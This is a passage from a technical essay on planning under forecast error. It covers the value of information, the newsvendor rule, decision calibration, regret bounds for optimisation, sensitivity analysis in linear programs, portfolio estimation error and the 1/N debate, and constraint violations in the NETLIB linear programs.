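EVPI = 1,400 − 1,200 = 200.

The 1970 paper *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the EVPI as an upper bound on what a planner should spend on a survey or other investigation. The firm's VSS of 300 and EVPI of 200 add up to 500, the average regret of the expected-value plan. The firm can save the 300 with the forecast it already has, but needs new information to save any of the 200. For the depot with the two electricity prices, the VSS is zero but the EVPI is not. If its operator knew hour 2's price before choosing, the depot would pay $15 or $20, saving $2.50 on average.

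The best capacity follows from considering one unit at a time. An extra unit costs 10 whatever happens, and saves 50 if demand exceeds the capacity already bought. It is worth buying as long as

50 × P(D > x) > 10,

or as long as the chance of a shortage is above 20 per cent. This is the frost grower's rule from the cost-loss model, with C = 10 and L = 50, applied to each unit in turn. The firm should therefore buy the smallest capacity that covers demand with a probability of at least

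(50 − 10) / 50 = 0.8.

That capacity is the 0.8 quantile of demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. A capacity of 100, 120 or 139 has only a 0.5 probability of covering demand, so the firm buys 140. If demand were normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20, the rule would give about 137.

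The mean is a good choice only when the two kinds of error cost about the same and the distribution is roughly symmetric. If a shortage cost 20 a unit instead of 50, the ratio would be 0.5, and every capacity from 100 to 140 would cost 1,400 on average, so 120 would be no better than the others.

Lopsided distributions can make the mean much more misleading. In an example from the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, a quantity is −1 with probability 1 − ε and 1/ε − 1 with probability ε, so its mean is 0. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a planner must choose −1 or 1 to minimise the expected distance from the quantity. If the quantity equalled its mean, both choices would be at distance 1. But the expected distance is 2.96 for choosing 1 and 1 for choosing −1.

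Amazon's delivery stations face a version of the capacity problem, with idle staff if the forecast of next week's parcels is too high and possible overtime if it is too low. In *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry*, Casadei, Grupp and colleagues (2025) estimate both costs for each station and shift its forecast towards the cheaper error. Where surplus capacity costs twice as much per parcel as a shortage, they lower the forecast until demand falls below it only one week in three, as the newsvendor rule requires.

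In a backtest on 2024 data from Amazon's European network, shifting the forecasts toward the side where errors cost less saved an estimated $5.1 million a year. Forecasts with no error would have saved $25.7 million, so the shift captured about a fifth of the possible gain. Capturing most of the rest would probably have required knowing more about demand.

### A farm where the mean is nearly good enough

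The farmer problem, from a textbook by John Birge and François Louveaux, has a much smaller VSS. *The Farmers Problem* (Vatn, 2024) gives the full data and solutions. A farmer must divide 500 acres among wheat, corn and sugar beets before knowing whether yields will be normal, 20 per cent higher or 20 per cent lower, all equally likely. The farmer needs 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn to feed cattle, and can sell any surplus but must buy any shortfall at a higher price. Beets sell for $36 a ton up to 6,000 tons, and for $10 a ton beyond that.

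| | Expected-value plan | Best plan on average |
|---|---|---|
| Acres of wheat, corn and beets | 120, 80, 300 | 170, 80, 250 |
| Profit in a good year | $148,000 | $167,000 |
| Profit in a normal year | $118,600 | $109,350 |
| Profit in a bad year | $55,120 | $48,820 |
| Average profit | $107,240 | $108,390 |

The VSS is $1,150, about 1.1 per cent of profit. With perfect information the farmer would earn about $115,406 on average, so the EVPI is about $7,016, or about six times the VSS. This farmer would gain more from a good seasonal forecast than from a better planning method, while the opposite is true of the firm buying capacity.

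The expected-value plan grows exactly 6,000 tons of beets in a normal year, so in a good year it has 1,200 tons to sell at the low price. The other plan reaches 6,000 tons only in a good year, and a farmer who switched to it would earn less in the other two years out of three. The difference in average profit is small because the farmer can adjust after the harvest by buying and selling, and even surplus beets sell for $10 a ton.

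Using mean yields causes a larger error in the budget than in the plan. The model predicts a profit of $118,600, which is $11,360 more than its plan earns on average. This gap comes entirely from the curvature of the profit function, so it would arise even for a plan chosen at random, unlike the gap that comes from selecting the plan with the best estimate.

### Peaks

A peak charge depends on a maximum, which is another convex function. Suppose a site's load in each of two hours will be 80 or 120 kW, independently and with equal probability. Both means are 100 kW, so a model that uses the means predicts a peak of 100. But the peak is 80 only if both loads are low, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 120. The expected peak is

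¼ × 80 + ¾ × 120 = 110 kW.

The error can change the plan. If the site could run different equipment with a steady load of 105 kW in both hours, a model using the means would rule it out, even though its peak is on average 5 kW lower than the original equipment's.

A planner also needs the joint distribution of the two loads, not just the distribution of each hour's load. The expected peak is 100 kW if the loads always move together and 120 kW if one is always high when the other is low. The understatement also grows with the number of hours. Four independent hours of this kind have an expected peak of 117.5 kW, and the Monash challenge charged for the highest of 2,880 quarter-hours.

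### What a calibrated forecast guarantees

A planner who has a probabilistic forecast can minimise the average cost over the forecast distribution. If the forecast is calibrated, the plan's average cost will match the prediction. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof. Let q be a forecast distribution, and let x(q) be the plan with the lowest average cost under q. If the forecast is calibrated, outcomes follow q on the occasions when the forecaster issues q, so the average cost of x(q) on those occasions equals its predicted cost. The same is true of any other plan chosen using only q. Since x(q) has the lowest predicted cost, no other rule that uses only the forecast can have a lower average cost.

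The firm buying capacity can therefore trust the prediction of 1,400 from the full distribution. Demand also averages 120 on days when the point forecast is 120, but that does not guarantee an accurate prediction of a cost that is not linear in demand.

Simeone stresses that the guarantee holds on average, not on each occasion. It also covers uninformative forecasts, such as the constant "30 per cent" chance of rain. Suppose demand is always 140 on market days, which are half of all days, and 100 on the others. A forecaster who ignores the calendar and gives the two levels equal probability every day is calibrated, and the firm pays 1,400, as predicted. A forecaster who checks the calendar is also calibrated, and the firm pays 1,200 on average, again as predicted.

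A planner with several calibrated forecasts may also not know which probability to use. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that the same set of calibrated forecasts can be consistent with many true probabilities. For example, two calibrated forecasters may both give a 60 per cent chance of rain in a place where it rains on half of all days. The chance is 60 per cent if they used the same evidence, but about 69 per cent if their evidence was independent.

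### Calibration for a particular decision

Checking full calibration takes an impractical amount of data when there are many possible outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore proposed decision calibration, which tests a forecast only in ways that matter to a chosen group of decision-makers. Let Y be the actual outcome and Ŷ an outcome drawn at random from the forecast q. The forecast is decision calibrated if

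E[f(x(q), Ŷ)] = E[f(x(q), Y)]

for every cost function f in the group and every rule x(q) that is optimal for some cost function in the group. The left side is the predicted cost and the right side the actual average. In practice, the test sorts the forecasts by the action they lead to and checks that predictions and outcomes agree on average within each action.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance of frost on half of all nights and 6 per cent on the other half, but frost comes on 4 per cent of the nights in each half. The forecast is not calibrated. The earlier grower, who pays $1,000 for protection and would lose $10,000 to frost without it, never protects, because both chances are below the 10 per cent threshold. The predicted and actual losses both average $400 a night, so for this grower the forecast is as good as a calibrated one.

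A grower who stands to lose $20,000 has a threshold of 5 per cent and protects on the "6 per cent" nights. This grower expects to pay an average of $700 a night but pays $900. Ignoring the forecast and never protecting would cost $800 a night.

Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration makes predictions of cost accurate and ensures "no regret". A decision-maker with no regret cannot do better by adopting a rule designed for another cost function in the group, though the plan may still look poor in hindsight.

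One study tested a method for correcting forecasts on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than predicted. Afterwards, the two almost matched. In a wider test on the same images, with 500 randomly generated cost functions and three possible actions, the correction reduced this gap but lowered the loss itself only slightly, so it improved the decision-makers' estimates of their losses more than their decisions. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday images, the benefits were smaller with 1,000 categories than with ten.

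The guarantee applies to averages and to rules that depend only on the forecast. It requires more data as the number of actions grows, so it suits a choice among three treatments better than a choice among billions of feasible timetables.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, strengthened the result for a finite number of actions and a utility that is linear in the outcome. Average cost meets the linearity condition if the forecast gives a probability for every scenario, because average cost is then a weighted sum of those probabilities. They showed that if the forecast is decision calibrated, treating it as true is the rule that does best in the worst case consistent with what the planner knows about the forecast's calibration.

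With weaker guarantees, the planner should be more cautious. If the only guarantee is that the forecast has no overall bias, the best worst-case rule is to ignore its daily changes and always plan on the long-run mean. Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious but less extreme rule on bike-sharing data, with three capacity levels to choose from. Under ordinary conditions, acting on the forecast directly gave an average utility of 0.474, against 0.463 for the cautious rule. When they altered the outcomes to hurt direct use of the forecast as much as possible without violating the known calibration condition, direct use averaged 0.393 and the cautious rule 0.412.

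Costs that are not linear in the outcome are harder to handle. One approach is to rewrite such a cost as a linear function of m features of the outcome, such as its square. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) does this for forecasts issued one after another. But m can be enormous, and Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, proved that even checking decision calibration takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as √m. The number of samples needed does not depend on m if decision-makers respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability that falls as its predicted cost rises. An optimisation solver does not respond smoothly, because it always returns the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

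Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so other work addresses the remaining error. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives formulas for adjusting a decision threshold, such as the grower's, to limit the worst-case harm when the size of the calibration error is known. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures of calibration error that bound the harm to any decision-maker and that an analyst can estimate from a small sample.

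Decision calibration can also fail when conditions change. If the "6 per cent" nights become three-quarters of the total, and frost still comes on 4 per cent of nights of each kind, the grower who never protects has a predicted loss of $500 a night and an actual loss of $400. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) studies this problem for controllers that repeatedly plan ahead from forecasts, and provides a way to test in advance which shifts a forecast can withstand.

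In a simulation of 100,000 episodes, Preciado could not certify the original forecast's cost predictions at the chosen tolerance for any of the shifts considered, but the corrected forecast passed for all of them. A correction tailored to the controller's decisions reduced the average cost by 2.6 per cent, while a general-purpose correction of the same complexity reduced it by 3.2 per cent.

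## How a forecast error changes the best cost and the best plan

When the van depot's forecaster slightly revised the two electricity prices, the lowest available cost rose by only 2.5 per cent, from $20 to $20.50, but the whole charging session moved to the other hour. To keep these effects apart, operations researchers use two functions. The value function gives the lowest cost at each possible set of input values,

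v(c) = minimum of f(x, c) over all feasible plans x,

and the solution map gives the plan x(c) that achieves it. A small change in the forecast often produces a small change in the first and a large change in the second.

### A limit on regret

Suppose the planner knows the constraints, and the forecast misjudges the cost of every feasible plan by at most e. Let x̂ be the plan chosen from the forecast and x* the best plan in hindsight. The true cost of x̂ is at most e above its forecast cost. Its forecast cost is no higher than that of x*, because the solver preferred it. And the forecast cost of x* is at most e above its true cost. Therefore

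f(x̂, c) ≤ f(x̂, ĉ) + e ≤ f(x*, ĉ) + e ≤ f(x*, c) + 2e,

so regret is at most 2e. A similar argument shows that the forecast misjudges the best cost, v, by at most e. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the cost function, and it holds for integer programs as well as linear ones. A version that allows for an imperfect solver comes from van de Poll (2026), in *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity*. If the solver stops at a plan within δ of the optimum, regret is at most 2e + δ, and a better search reduces only δ.

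On the day when the depot's prices turned out to be 22 and 19 cents, the forecast was wrong by $2 for each hour. The bound is therefore $4, and the actual regret was $3. Regret came close to the bound because the two errors had opposite signs, which made the chosen hour look too cheap and the rejected hour too expensive. Writing d(x) for the true cost of a plan minus its forecast cost, the same steps give a sharper result:

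regret ≤ d(x̂) − d(x*).

An error that is the same for every plan cancels out and causes no regret.

Finding e is difficult because it is the largest error over all feasible plans, while analysts usually report an average error on validation data, which are past cases they held back when fitting the forecasting model. Suppose a carrier has 1,000 routes to choose from, and its cost estimates are exact for 999 but $100 too low for the last. The average error is 10 cents, but if the underestimate makes the last route look cheapest, the carrier will choose it and may lose up to $100.

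Van de Poll's own example is a college with 36 working practices, each in one of three states. That allows about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ combinations, but the college had outcome data for only 13 teams. The best model of teacher absenteeism had a mean absolute error of 0.042, but this average does not limit the error for a combination no team has tried. When the objective is linear, a planner can at least calculate e from the worst price error. If the depot buys 100 kWh and no price is wrong by more than 2 cents, e is $2.

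### Three models compared

The 2e bound can be far above the actual regret, especially when the cost function is smooth. Suppose a factory earns t for each unit it makes, and making x units costs x²/2. It maximises profit by minimising

x²/2 − tx.

The best output is x = t, and the minimum is −t²/2. If the factory plans on a forecast t̂ instead, its regret is

(t̂²/2 − t t̂) − (−t²/2) = (t̂ − t)²/2.

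With t = 1 and a forecast 10 per cent too high, the regret is 0.005, or 1 per cent of the best possible profit of 0.5. Regret grows with the square of the error, so a 20 per cent error loses 4 per cent of that profit and a 1 per cent error loses only 0.01 per cent.

In one linear program, a workshop divides 100 hours between two products. The first earns $10.00 an hour and the second $9.90, so the best plan spends all 100 hours on the first and earns $1,000. If the forecast for the first product falls to $9.80, the best plan moves all 100 hours to the second. If the first product would still have earned $10.00, the workshop earns $990 instead of $1,000, a loss of 1 per cent. If the lower forecast was right, keeping the old plan would have earned $980 instead of $990, also a loss of about 1 per cent.

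The third model is an integer program. A delivery firm uses vans that hold 100 parcels each, so it needs one van for 100 parcels and two for 101.

| Model | True value | Forecast | Best plan | Plan from the forecast | Regret as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | t = 1 | t = 1.1 | make 1 unit | make 1.1 units | 1% |
| Linear | $10.00 an hour | $9.80 an hour | 100 hours on product 1 | 100 hours on product 2 | 1% |
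| Integer | 100 parcels | 101 parcels | 1 van | 2 vans | 100% |

In the linear program, a 2 per cent error changes the entire plan but costs no more than the 10 per cent error in the smooth problem. In the integer program for the vans, a 1 per cent error doubles the cost, and an error in the other direction would leave a parcel behind. The 2e bound doesn't apply to the integer program because the number of parcels appears in a constraint.

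The value function for n parcels is the number of vans needed, which is n/100 rounded up. It stays at one van for 1 to 100 parcels, then jumps to two for 101 to 200. Like a van, the depot's charging session could not be split, so the depot's cost jumped by $1 when the forecast of its other load rose by 2 kW.

The relative size of the step depends on the scale of the problem. Going from 5,000 to 5,001 parcels takes the firm from 50 vans to 51, an increase of 2 per cent. If the firm knows the number of parcels and only the hire prices of different vans are uncertain, its best cost changes continuously with those prices, even though it must hire whole vans. The best choice of vans may still switch.

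### Why linear programs jump between corners

The workshop's feasible plans form a triangle on a graph, with hours spent on the first product on one axis and hours spent on the second on the other. Its corners are (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). All plans with the same earnings lie on a straight line, and the lines for higher earnings are parallel and further from the origin. The best plan lies on the furthest line that still touches the triangle. That line touches either a single corner or a whole edge.

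A change in hourly earnings tilts the line. As long as the first product earns more than the second, the last contact is at (100, 0) and the plan doesn't change. When the two earn the same, the line lies along the edge between the two outer corners, and every way of dividing the 100 hours is equally good. A slight further tilt moves the contact to (0, 100). With a curved boundary, or curved lines of equal cost, the point of contact would usually move gradually instead of jumping.

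A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. The workshop's best earnings are Lipschitz with L = 100, because changing either rate by $1 an hour changes them by at most $100. The best value of any linear program is also Lipschitz, though L may differ, if the feasible set is bounded and only the objective is uncertain. The solution map has no such L. Lowering the first rate from $9.901 to $9.899 moves all 100 hours, and a smaller change would do the same if the rate started closer to the tie.

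Changing a limit on the right-hand side of a linear program's constraints has a gentler effect. With one more hour available, the workshop spends one more hour on its better product. As long as a linear program still has an optimal plan, its best cost and its set of optimal plans each change by at most a constant multiple of the change in the limits (they are Lipschitz in the limits).

The plan is also Lipschitz in the objective if the cost is strongly convex. This means the cost function curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount m, so that moving a distance d from the best plan raises the cost by at least md²/2. Suppose the forecast cost is also this curved, and the forecast misjudges the slope of the cost by at most g. If x̂ is a distance d from x*, it truly costs at least md²/2 more than x*, but it looks at least md²/2 cheaper. The error in the slope can account for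 a discrepancy of at most gd. Therefore md² ≤ gd, and

d ≤ g/m and regret ≤ g²/(2m).

For the factory, m is 1 and a 10 per cent error makes g equal to 0.1, so the limits are 0.1 for the change in output and 0.005 for the regret. Both match the actual figures. These limits also hold when the plan must satisfy known linear constraints. They weaken as m approaches zero, and m is 0 for a linear program.

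### Shadow prices and sensitivity ranges

After solving a linear program, most solvers can report how far each number in the problem can move before the solution changes. The wheat and corn diet shows how to read this output. Its best menu was 2.5 kilograms of wheat and 0.5 kilograms of corn, at a cost of $1.30.

A shadow price is the change in the best cost when a constraint's limit rises by one unit. For the diet, it is 35 cents for minerals, 5 cents for vitamins and zero for protein, which the menu already supplies in excess. If the minerals requirement rises from 3 units to 4, the best menu becomes 3.75 kilograms of wheat and 0.25 of corn, and costs $1.65. Shadow prices can help a planner decide which estimates need the most care. A small error in the protein requirement has no effect on this menu, while an error of a tenth of a unit in the minerals requirement changes the cost by 3.5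 cents.

The sensitivity range of a price is the interval over which the current plan stays optimal if nothing else changes. With corn at 60 cents, the menu stays cheapest for any wheat price from 12 to 60 cents. With wheat at 40 cents, it stays cheapest for any corn price from 40 cents to $2. Inside the range, the buyer can keep the menu without solving the model again, but its cost changes by the price change times the quantity in the plan, so an extra 10 cents a kilogram for wheat adds 25 cents.

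Each shadow price also applies only within a range. The 35 cents for minerals applies to requirements between about 1.57 and 5 units. Below that range, the other two requirements already guarantee enough minerals, and the shadow price is zero. Above it, the best menu is all wheat, and each further unit costs 40 cents. At exactly 5 units, lowering the requirement saves 35 cents per unit and raising it costs 40, but a solver may report only one of these.

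Using a shadow price beyond its range underestimates the cost of a tighter requirement. At 7 units of minerals, it gives a cost of $2.70, but the true cost is $2.80. Using the current menu to predict cost beyond a price's range overestimates it, because the buyer can switch to other food. If wheat rose to $1, the current menu would cost $2.80, but three kilograms of corn would meet every requirement for $1.80.

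The ranges also apply only when a single number changes. Wheat at 55 cents and corn at 45 are each inside their own range, but together they make the current menu cost $1.60, against $1.35 for the all-corn menu. A standard safeguard is the 100 per cent rule, in which the planner expresses each price change as a percentage of the change permitted for that price and adds up the percentages. If the total is at most 100, the plan is still optimal. Here each change is 75 per cent of the permitted amount, so the total is 150 and the rule gives no assurance.

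A range shows when the plan will change, but not how much the change matters. At a wheat price of 61 cents, the best menu contains no wheat, but the old menu costs only 2.5 cents more. In an integer program, the ordinary shadow price can be misleading. If the delivery firm could hire fractions of a van, the shadow price of a parcel would be one-hundredth of a van. But the firm can hire only whole vans, so the next parcel adds either no van or one.

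### What happened with portfolios

Investment portfolios provide the longest-running test of how errors in an objective affect a plan. In the mean-variance model, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor chooses the share w of wealth to put in each asset so as to maximise

w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw,

where μ holds the assets' expected returns, Σ the variances and covariances of those returns, and γ the investor's aversion to risk. The variance term makes the problem strongly convex as long as no mix of the assets is free of risk. But if two assets are close substitutes, swapping one for the other hardly changes the risk, so m is tiny and the best portfolio is very sensitive to μ.

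*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example of how much a small forecast error can change the best plan. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the calculated best portfolio has 635 per cent of wealth in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second, where the negative weight means selling borrowed shares (short selling). This portfolio's true expected return is still 8 per cent, but its volatility is about 26 per cent. An investor who could not sell short would put everything in the first asset, with a volatility of 20 per cent, almost the same as for the even split.

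*On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means* (Best and Grauer, 1991) shows the same contrast. When the only constraint was that the weights add up to 1, the weights, expected return and variance could all be extremely sensitive to the estimated means. When Best and Grauer also banned negative weights, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's mean removed half the securities from the portfolio but barely changed its expected return and risk. A companion paper, *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems*, shows that the best weights are piecewise linear functions of the means. The weights can change very steeply, but they don't jump as in a linear program.

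In *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, Chopra and Ziemba (1993) measured which errors cost investors most. They took ten stocks from the Dow Jones index, treated estimates from monthly returns in the 1980s as the true values, and multiplied them by random factors to simulate errors. Ruling out short selling, they calculated the loss from holding the resulting portfolio instead of the optimal one, expressed as an equivalent amount of guaranteed cash. Errors in means were more than ten times as damaging as errors in variances, and more than twenty times as damaging as errors in covariances.

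Bengtsson (2003), in *The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection*, repeated the exercise with 30 stocks and 10,000 random draws per case, where Chopra and Ziemba had used 100 draws. With errors of the same size and no short selling, mistakes in the means cost at most 0.15 per cent, rather than several per cent. Bengtsson attributes the difference to an error in the earlier paper. The smaller loss still isn't negligible, because it is a share of the investor's whole wealth after one month, and the 30 stocks returned only about 1.1 per cent a month on average.

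Bengtsson also questioned the ranking of the errors. In one test, investors could hold a short position of up to 10 per cent of wealth in each stock. A very cautious investor then lost as much as 4.5 per cent from errors in the variances and covariances together, while errors in means never caused a loss of more than 0.6 per cent. But means are much harder to estimate. The typical error in Bengtsson's data was about 61 per cent for a mean, 7 per cent for a variance and 14 per cent for a covariance. With errors of these sizes and no short selling, errors in the means always did more damage, but the loss stayed below 1 per cent.

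DeMiguel and colleagues (2009) used actual returns to compare 14 portfolio models with the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of wealth in each of N assets. Each month they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. They judged the results partly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for the basic mean-variance model on three of the seven datasets.

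| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| Groups of US stocks and four factor portfolios | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With perfect estimates, optimising would have raised the Sharpe ratio well above that of equal shares (the 1/N rule), but estimation error removed the whole gain. None of the 14 models, several of which correct for estimation error, consistently beat the 1/N rule. Portfolios that minimised variance without short selling were among the best. They ignore expected returns, which are the hardest inputs to estimate.

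DeMiguel and colleagues also derived how much data the basic model needs. If the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the means, from M months of data, the optimised portfolio beats equal shares on average only if

M > N / (S*² − S₁²),

where S* and S₁ are the true Sharpe ratios of the best portfolio and of equal shares. With 25 assets and monthly ratios of 0.15 and 0.10, that takes 2,000 months. With unknown covariances and figures typical of US stocks, they calculated more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, or about 250 and 500 years. Adding assets can only improve the true optimum, but as *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) points out, it also adds parameters to estimate and so hurts performance on new data.

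### The dispute over "error maximisation"

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the main problem with mean-variance optimisation is its tendency to maximise the effects of input errors. *Efficient Asset Management* (Michaud, 1998) developed the argument and described the problem as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". Michaud (1989) still considered mean-variance optimisation better than many ad hoc methods at combining an investor's goals and constraints.

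Mark Kritzman replied in 2006 that this was hype. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a practitioners' guide to asset allocation, gives the intuition. Small errors in the estimates for similar assets may badly distort the portfolio's weights, but because the assets are similar, its returns will have much the same spread as those of the correct portfolio.

In a *Comment on* Kritzman's article, Michaud (2019) tested one of the article's examples, a choice among eight countries with nearly identical expected returns, by simulating investors who estimated the inputs from 60 months of returns. Their optimised portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for equal shares and 0.37 for the true optimum. For the investor least averse to risk, the optimised portfolios scored an average of 3.4 on Michaud's measure of utility, compared with 4.5 for equal shares and 4.6 for the true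 optimum. Michaud runs a firm that promotes an alternative method, but these results are easy to explain. The average annual return over five years of an asset with a volatility of 20 per cent a year has a standard error of about 9 percentage points (20/√5), which is too large to count as the kind of small error that Kritzman's intuition concerns.

Another reply is that the fault lies with the forecasts rather than the optimiser. According to Benefits Canada, a trade publication, Kritzman, Page and Turkington found that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones on new data when the inputs were simple but financially reasonable. They criticised the habit of using the last five years' average return as the forecast, according to the summary in Reasonable Deviations' *In Defense of Optimisation*.

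Alternatives to 1/N have done better against it on newer data, but still none beats it consistently. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the 1/N study with returns up to 2023. Alternatives had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in 19 of 72 comparisons, whereas the original study had 5 such cases. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the improvement to more volatile markets.

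More data also helped. On US industries, the basic model's Sharpe ratio was 0.065 with only the latest 120 months of data and 0.395 with all earlier data, compared with 0.221 for equal shares. The choice of test assets matters too. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li found that a group of mean-variance rules significantly beat equal shares in no more than a tenth of datasets.

### When a jump does little harm

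When an error in a linear objective makes the best plan jump to another, the loss starts at zero, where the two plans tie, and grows in proportion to how far the forecast has moved past that point. For the workshop, if the true rates are $10.00 and $9.90, the loss can never exceed $10, however wrong the forecast is, because only two plans can result and they differ by $10 at those rates.

The 2e bound also explains why the ban on short selling mattered so much. If the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, an error of one percentage point in the expected returns changes any portfolio's estimated return by at most one point. Regret is then at most two points, even if half the assets disappear from the portfolio. With unlimited short selling, the same error can change the estimate by any amount, so no finite e exists.

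A planner can use the bound to decide whether to switch when a new forecast changes the best plan. The planner calculates the cost of the old plan under the new forecast and compares it with the new optimum. If the difference is more than 2e, the new plan is certain to be cheaper. If it is less, either plan could be cheaper. When the depot's forecast changed to 20.6 and 20.5 cents, the new hour looked 10 cents cheaper for the session, so the choice remains open if the error in the session's cost could exceed 5 cents. The depot may then reasonably prefer the plan its staff have already prepared for, since the model leaves out the cost of changing it. The test assumes that both plans remain feasible, so it does not cover a delivery firm that has booked one van and receives 101 parcels.

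## Plans that break their constraints

Optimised plans are especially exposed to forecast errors in their constraints, because a solver often lowers the cost by using up slack.

### Why the best plan has so little slack

The cheapest menu in the diet problem supplies exactly the 3 units of minerals required. The menu of three kilograms of wheat and one of corn, which is also feasible, costs 50 cents more and supplies 4 units. If both grains contain 5 per cent less of every nutrient than the buyer assumed, the cheapest menu supplies 2.85 units of minerals and falls short of the requirement, while the more expensive one supplies 3.8 and still meets it.

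Larger linear programs have the same weakness in more places. A solver normally returns a corner of the feasible set, where several constraints bind at once. In a diet problem of any size, a corner menu with k foods usually meets k nutrient requirements exactly, as the two-food menu does here. A production plan with hundreds of non-zero quantities can therefore have hundreds of binding constraints. (A curved objective may have its optimum away from every limit, as in the example of the factory whose costs rose with the square of its output.)

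Suppose the error in a binding constraint is as likely to help as to hurt. The plan then breaks that constraint with probability one half, however small the error is. A more accurate forecast makes the violation smaller but no less likely. With m binding constraints and independent errors,

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1/2)ᵐ.

That is 75 per cent for two constraints and 99.9 per cent for ten.

Correlation between the errors can greatly change the figure for ten constraints. If a single cause, such as the weather, pushes all ten errors in the same direction, the constraints hold or fail together, and the chance of a failure is only 50 per cent. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one constraint fails is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Each error can then be written as a shared random number minus one specific to that constraint,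 with all eleven numbers drawn independently from the same distribution. If a positive error breaks a constraint, all ten hold only when the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, which has a probability of 1/11.

Negatively correlated errors make a plan even more likely to break a constraint. If a forecaster knows the total load of two sites but not how it divides between them, an overestimate for one site is an underestimate for the other. If both sites' limits are binding, one of them is exceeded every time. In all these cases half the binding constraints fail on average, and correlation affects only whether they fail together.

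When a plan uses all the power that appears to be spare, its chance of exceeding the limit can be more than one half, because the solver also chooses when to use it. Suppose two hours have the same true load, and a van depot charges in the hour with the lower forecast, using all the apparent spare power. The depot will exceed the limit unless both forecasts are too high. If the errors are independent and each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of exceeding the limit is three-quarters.

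### Small errors in 90 linear programs

These probabilities don't measure how serious the violations are. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) measured the violations on 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of mostly real-world linear programs that developers use to test solvers. They found the optimal plan for each problem, changed the data slightly and checked the same plan against the changed constraints.

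*Robust optimization*, a later survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), gives their rules for deciding which numbers were uncertain. They treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact. An equality has no slack, so almost any error would have broken it. In the inequalities, they also treated a coefficient as exact if it was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They applied random errors of up to 0.01 per cent to the remaining coefficients, such as 8.598819, which looked like measurements or estimates.

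In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan then broke at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of the fixed number on the right-hand side of the inequality. The violation was over 100 per cent in six of the 13 and reached 210,000 per cent in a problem called PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009). The plans for the other 77 problems may also have broken constraints, but by no more than 50 per cent.

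### Constraint 372 of PILOT4

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387. In the optimal plan, only eight of those variables are nonzero.

| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the plan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₈₈₀ | 1 | 104,958.3 | 104,958.3 |
| x₈₂₇ | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,660.8 |
| x₈₇₀ | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404.4 |
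| x₈₇₁ | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405.4 |
| x₈₂₈ | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,842.9 |
| x₈₄₉ | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560.3 |
| x₈₂₆ | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036.3 |
| x₈₂₉ | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −24.8 |

The negative products add up to about −104,935. Together with the positive one they leave 23.4, so the constraint is binding. Now suppose the coefficient of 1 is exact and each of the others may be wrong by 0.1 per cent. In the worst case, all seven negative products grow by 0.1 per cent, which lowers the sum by 104.9. That is about 450 per cent of the right-hand side. In general,

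worst violation = (relative error) × (total size of the uncertain products) / (right-hand side),

and in this constraint the uncertain products are nearly 4,500 times the right-hand side.

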